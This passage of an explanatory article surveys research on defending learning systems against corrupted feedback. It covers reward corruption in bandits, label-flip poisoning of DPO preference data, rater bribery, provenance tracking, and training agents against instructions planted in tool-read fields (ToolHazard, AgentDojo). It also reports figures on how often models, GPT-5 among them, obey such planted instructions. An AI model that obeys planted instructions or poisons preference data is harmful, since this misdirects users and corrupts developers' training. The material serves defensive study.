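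Learning C along the way doesn't solve the problem. Suppose option 1 always earns 0.5. In world A, option 2 earns 0.4. In world B, it earns 0.6, but an attacker lowers the reward to 0.4 whenever the learner tries it. The learner can't tell these worlds apart. If it is efficient in world A, it might try option 2 only 10,000 times in a million rounds, losing 1,000 in total. In world B, the attacker can then hide the better option with a budget of just 2,000, and the learner loses 0.1 in each of the other 990,000 rounds.

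A learner that expected an attack of this size would keep trying option 2 until the attacker's budget ran out. But it would have to do the same in world A, where the data is honest and each extra attempt loses 0.1 in reward. He et al. proved that this conflict is general. If a method is nearly optimal on honest data and doesn't know C, an attacker with a budget of about √*T* can make it lose a fixed amount per round. Over a million rounds, that budget is enough to corrupt roughly one reward in a thousand.

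The conflict depends on what the attacker can see. According to *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026), some methods don't need to know C in advance if they face a weaker attacker, who must set the false rewards before seeing the learner's choice. People who rate a public assistant's answers have already seen them, so the stronger attacker, who sees the choice first, seems more realistic for such an assistant.

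*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) also allows the true rewards to change in every round. Its algorithm still needs C and the total number of rounds as inputs, and neither is known for an agent deployed indefinitely.

### When the attacker never leaves

Assuming a fixed corruption budget *C* is reasonable when the attack eventually ends. If an attacker instead supplies a constant share ε of the feedback, *C* is ε*T*, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds *T*. Dividing the bound by *T* gives an average loss of about *d*/√*T* + *d*ε per round. More data shrinks the first term but not the second.

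The table shows this average for ten features, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a value above 1 provides no guarantee.

| Rounds | Budget fixed at 1,000 | Attacker corrupts 1% of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0011 | 0.101 |

Against the lasting attacker, 99 million extra rounds improve the guarantee by less than 0.01. With 10% false feedback, the guarantee would never fall below 1. A better proof wouldn't help much, because the lower bounds also grow in proportion to C. The developer has to reduce the attacker's share of the feedback, perhaps by finding and removing the false accounts.

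Some researchers therefore state their guarantees in terms of the share of corrupted data. Mandal (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assumed that an attacker has corrupted a share ε of a fixed set of comparisons. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) does the same for several agents with different preferences. The best possible bounds for related problems are proportional to ε, while one of the 2026 paper's bounds is proportional to √ε. Cutting the corrupted share from 4% to 1% would reduce the first kind of bound to a quarter of its size, but the second only to half. These guarantees also require the honest data to cover enough of what the agents might do, which is hard to ensure on rare topics.

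### Preference tuning that expects reversed labels

Language models usually learn from far more complicated data than bandits do, but a similar idea works for a simple form of DPO. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, by Yang, Xu and Lai, builds on their earlier finding that each reversed label shifts training by a fixed amount in a fixed direction.

For each comparison, ordinary DPO minimises the loss −log σ(*z*), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and

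*z* = β × (change in log-probability of the preferred answer − change in log-probability of the rejected answer)

If the model scores answers by a weighted sum of features, reversing a label shifts the training step by a fixed multiple, β, of the difference between the two answers' features. The shift is the same size whichever answer won, so a developer can calculate how much each label could distort the training step without knowing which labels are false.

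The main method, Trim-K, removes the *K* comparisons with the largest possible shifts and minimises the average DPO loss on the rest. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight. Both assume that the attacker has reversed at most *K* labels. If the true number is higher, the guarantee no longer applies.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 comparisons could each shift training by 1.5, and the rest by 0.2. An attacker who reverses the first 100 can shift ordinary DPO's average training step by up to 100 × 1.5/1,000 = 0.15. After trimming, an attacker who reverses 100 of the remaining labels can shift it by at most 100 × 0.2/900, or about 0.022. But removing 100 comparisons also changes the training, by up to 0.17 under the paper's general limit. Together, the two limits come to about 0.19, which is more than the 0.15 possible without trimming. The paper's general formula always gives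 a total larger than the limit without trimming, so trimming helps only if the comparisons it removes are fairly redundant.

Yang, Xu and Lai tested the methods on 160,000 comparisons of Reddit posts and reversed 30% of the labels in three ways. In the targeted attack, they chose reversals that would push the model in the opposite direction from honest training. The table gives each model's distance from a model trained with ordinary DPO on honest data. A distance of 0 means identical behaviour.

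| Method | No attack | Random reversals | Reversals with the largest shifts | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with a penalty for moving far from the starting point | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with the same penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random noise | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

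Trim-K did very well when the attacker reversed exactly the labels that Trim-K removes. Against the targeted attack, it did worse than no defence because 58% of the comparisons it removed had honest labels. With the penalty, it did better than ordinary DPO, mostly because of the penalty.

### Why a cure for noise can magnify an attack

The correction for random noise was the best method against random reversals and the worst against the targeted attack. It assumes that every label has the same independent chance ε of being wrong and replaces the usual loss ℓ(*z*) with

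((1 − ε) × ℓ(*z*) − ε × ℓ(−*z*)) / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.3, this is 1.75ℓ(*z*) − 0.75ℓ(−*z*), or 1.75 times the loss for the recorded choice minus 0.75 times the loss for the opposite choice. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, the errors cancel on average, leaving the loss for honest data.

The cancellation needs true and false labels on the same kinds of comparison. If an attacker reverses every label on one topic, no true labels remain there to cancel the false ones, and the correction strengthens the attack. For example, when the model already gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.8, the correction increases the label's pull on the model from 0.2 to 0.95.

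### The price of trimming honest data

The researchers call 30% a severe test, and trimming looks much less attractive against smaller attacks. They repeated the targeted attack on three datasets with 6,000 comparisons each. When the attacker reversed 5% of the labels, adding the penalty moved the model further from honest training than the attack did. On the Reddit comparisons, the distance was 0.030 with Trim-K and the penalty, compared with 0.015 for ordinary DPO. With 30% reversed, the same defence cut the distance from 0.110 to 0.039. If a developer faces attacks on well under 1% of the data, this defence could easily do more harm than good.

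Choosing *K* is also difficult. Preparing for 30% false labels when there was no attack produced a distance of 0.018 in the larger dataset, or 0.007 with the softer version. In another test, the attacker reversed 20% of the labels, and the researchers picked the *K* that brought the model closest to honest training. That *K* was below the true number of false labels in 21 of 36 cases, so the setting that worked best often had no guarantee. Choosing *K* this way also required a model trained on honest data, which a real developer wouldn't have.

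The proofs cover only models that score answers by a weighted sum. In a small neural network, the shift caused by a reversed label changes during training, although combining trimming with the penalty still helped in a preliminary test with a 30% attack. These experiments also measure distance as an average over ordinary prompts, so they could miss a backdoor.

### A small amount of trusted data

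Even a small amount of verified data may expose a large attack. In the earlier example of two password managers, 1,000 false votes made it look as if 85% of people preferred answer B. Suppose a developer asks 20 vetted people to compare the same answers, and 18 choose A. If 85% of people really preferred B, the chance of this result would be less than one in a trillion.

The developer needs 20 trusted ratings for every question an attacker might choose. Covering 50,000 questions would take a million ratings, so in practice the developer would check only those where a false answer could do serious harm. Trusted raters are also attractive targets, because an attacker who would need hundreds of fake accounts to outvote the public could instead bribe 11 of the 20 raters.

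Limiting each person's influence makes the open vote harder to rig. With one vote per account on each question, the attacker in the password example needs 161 accounts instead of one busy account. If the service also counts votes only from people who have paid for a $20 subscription, the attack costs at least $3,220. That may be enough to deter a small company, but the service loses the opinions of everyone who uses it for free. The one-vote limit also reduces experts' influence, since a pharmacist who knows a rare drug well gets the same vote as somebody guessing.

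### Keeping track of where data came from

Ratings are linked to accounts, but an agent often loses track of where documents and memories came from when it summarises them. A provenance record keeps this information, so the agent can treat a hotel's website differently from its user's instructions. A digital signature can confirm that a message was signed with a particular sender's key, but the sender may be dishonest or someone may have stolen the key.

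Provenance survives rewriting only if every new note inherits the lowest trust level among its sources. This is safe but can soon make almost everything untrusted. If 10% of an agent's notes come from strangers and each new note draws on five old ones chosen at random, about 41% of the new notes depend on a stranger. If each note in the next generation draws on five of these, the figure rises to 93%. Developers then need someone to check notes and restore their trusted status, and an attacker can target this checking process as well.

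Designers could also store untrusted content separately, so that the agent can look it up but can't turn it into skills or training data. This limits the agent more when more of its useful information comes from outside. Karunanidhi's strictest trust weights, for example, made the agent fail nearly every question whose answer came from outside. A strict barrier is therefore better suited to an agent that pays invoices than to one that does research on the web.

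An agent's own work also needs checking, even if no outsider contributed to it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, built a system that writes, stores and reuses small programs to block dangerous actions. A language model judged that more than 20% of the new programs had security weaknesses. A separate auditing agent reduced the share from 44.78% to 8.20% for programming tasks with one model. The researchers didn't test the auditor against an attacker trying to get a flawed program past it.

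### Practice against planted instructions

The other approach is to expose an agent to attacks during training. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to build simulated workplaces such as hospital and banking systems. An attacking program looks for a text field that the agent will read during its task, then plants an instruction there. During reinforcement learning, the agent gains reward for completing the user's task and loses reward for following the planted instruction. Doing nothing earns no reward, so the agent can't succeed by refusing everything.

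Building these environments is cheap. Each one cost about $0.59 in model usage, each task about $0.03 and each attack about $0.05. At those rates, the 60 training environments, 300 tasks and 1,800 attacks cost about $140, not counting discarded environments or the training itself.

The table shows how often planted instructions succeeded against two small language models. AgentDojo is a separate set of tests that other researchers built.

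| Training | 8-billion-parameter model, ToolHazard tests | Same model, AgentDojo | 4-billion-parameter model, ToolHazard tests | Same model, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 29% | 25% | 14% |
| Tasks without attackers | 19% | 27% | 32% | 13% |
| Tasks with attackers | 18% | 18% | 23% | 7% |

The AgentDojo results are encouraging because the models had not trained on its environments or tasks. Both models also completed more of their users' tasks after training. But on ToolHazard's own tests, the larger model gained almost as much from practising without attackers, perhaps because an agent that is better at its job is harder to distract.

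Mou and colleagues also trained the larger model on three wordings of planted instructions and tested it on three others. Attacks using the test wordings succeeded 37.19% of the time before training, 28.75% after training without attackers, and 26.92% after training on the first three wordings. Training against attackers therefore accounts for less than two of the ten percentage points of improvement, which is weak evidence that its benefit transfers to new attacks.

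Other results from the same tests suggest that a model can resist familiar attacks and still be vulnerable to newer ones. GPT-5, a commercial model since overtaken by newer ones, followed about 1% of planted instructions written in a style common in earlier research, but 59% of those in a newer style. Mou and colleagues' attackers used only six styles and never invented their own, and the researchers leave naturally occurring attacks to future work.

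All of these tests measure whether an agent obeys an instruction while doing a task. A continually learning agent also has to avoid saving false information. Training it to refuse planted commands might help, but a false statement may contain no command to refuse.

### Ten rounds against persuasive agents

In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) trained attackers along with their targets. In a simplified model of New York City, 150 travelling agents tried to reach their destinations while 100 others tried to talk them into taking routes past billboards. The travellers didn't know which agents were in which group. After each round, the researchers used KTO to train both groups on examples of good and bad conduct from their latest conversations.

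Over ten rounds, the share of travellers who reached their destinations rose unevenly from 46.0% to a high of 57.3% in round ten. The share who passed a billboard never fell below 70.7%, a low it reached in round eight. The agent was therefore safest in round eight but most useful in round ten.

The travellers rejected more than 90% of individual attempts to misdirect them, but the final results were much worse than that rate suggests. Even if each attempt had only an independent 10% chance of success, 12 attempts would mislead about 72% of travellers. Repeated attempts also seemed to wear the travellers down. Of those who rejected the first bad suggestion, 84.6% still ended up at a billboard. The figure was 56.6% for travellers who met one attacker and 94.8% for those who met several. Some of these visits may have been chance, because the measure counts anyone who passed a billboard for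 any reason.

The study doesn't show whether the gains would carry over to different attackers. Every agent came from the same family of language models, and the map and billboards never changed, so travellers may have learned which places to avoid instead of whom to distrust. The attackers improved during the experiment, but the travellers had trained against these same attackers. In a harder test, the billboards would move, and people who had studied the finished agent would attack it with unlimited attempts.
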